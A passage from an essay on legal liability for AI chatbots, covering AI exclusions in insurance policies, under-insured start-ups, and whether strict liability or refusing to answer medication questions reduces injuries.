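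Insurers have recently started to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered exclusions for generative AI since January 2026 (Recamara, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*). By September they were on thousands of general liability policies (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). Lucas (2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*) finds them spreading to professional policies too and says most businesses have not checked their cover.

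Two kinds of insurance could both exclude the patient's claim. General liability insurance covers bodily injury but often excludes professional services. Professional liability insurance for technology companies covers wrong information but often excludes bodily injury. A company that called its chatbot an expert adviser might therefore lose general liability cover for the injury without gaining professional liability cover. The professional policy fits the taxpayer's $8,000 loss much better, unless it excludes AI.

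The exclusions may themselves lead to lawsuits. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Lyons (2026, *Arising Out of AI?*) also expects disputes over what the exclusions cover. American courts tend to favour the policyholder when a policy is ambiguous.

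The largest chatbot companies could pay $6 million a year without insurance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks that companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft could survive even a $20 billion liability, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. A start-up with $1 million in assets, by contrast, can lose only $1 million, however many people it injures, so the threat of a $12 million bill gives it no reason to spend $4 million on a check. An insurer might insist on the check before selling it a policy, but if insurers exclude AI altogether, nobody will do this.

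Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, expects insurance to reduce harm mainly for rare catastrophes. For frequent, smaller accidents involving a company's own customers, such as the painkiller injuries, Trout sees much less evidence that uninsured companies take too little care. That view is more convincing for products whose risks customers can judge than for a chatbot that sounds as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

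### Whether liability deters useful free answers

The best argument against strict liability for free chatbots is that the provider would pay for all the harm while collecting only a small part of the benefit. If an answer is worth 50 cents to the user, the company might earn 5 cents, a tenth of that. A business that charged 15 cents for the same answer would accept strict liability and keep offering the service.

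Refusal can also cause injuries. Suppose that people who get no answer guess, and that three in every million are hurt. Refusing 100 million questions would then lead to 300 injuries, compared with 100 if the company had answered them with the database check. If people called a pharmacist instead, and one in two million was hurt, there would be 50 injuries. The case for making companies stop answering therefore depends on what users do after a refusal, and there seems to be no good evidence on this for medication questions.

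However, a company should not escape all responsibility because free access is valuable. In the model, a company that earns 5 cents per answer never refuses to answer under a negligence rule. It refuses only if it earns less than the 4 cents that the check costs. An answer that earns too little to cover such a basic precaution may not be worth giving, unless users value it far more than advertisers do.

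Legislators could also require the check directly. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell compares liability with regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether victims are likely to sue, and what each system costs to run. Chatbot companies know more about their systems than regulators do, and the largest can pay for the harm, which favours liability. But if few victims sue, liability gives even a rich company little reason to act. A legal requirement to check drug combinations would work even if no patient sued, although the remaining 100 injured users would still need compensation.
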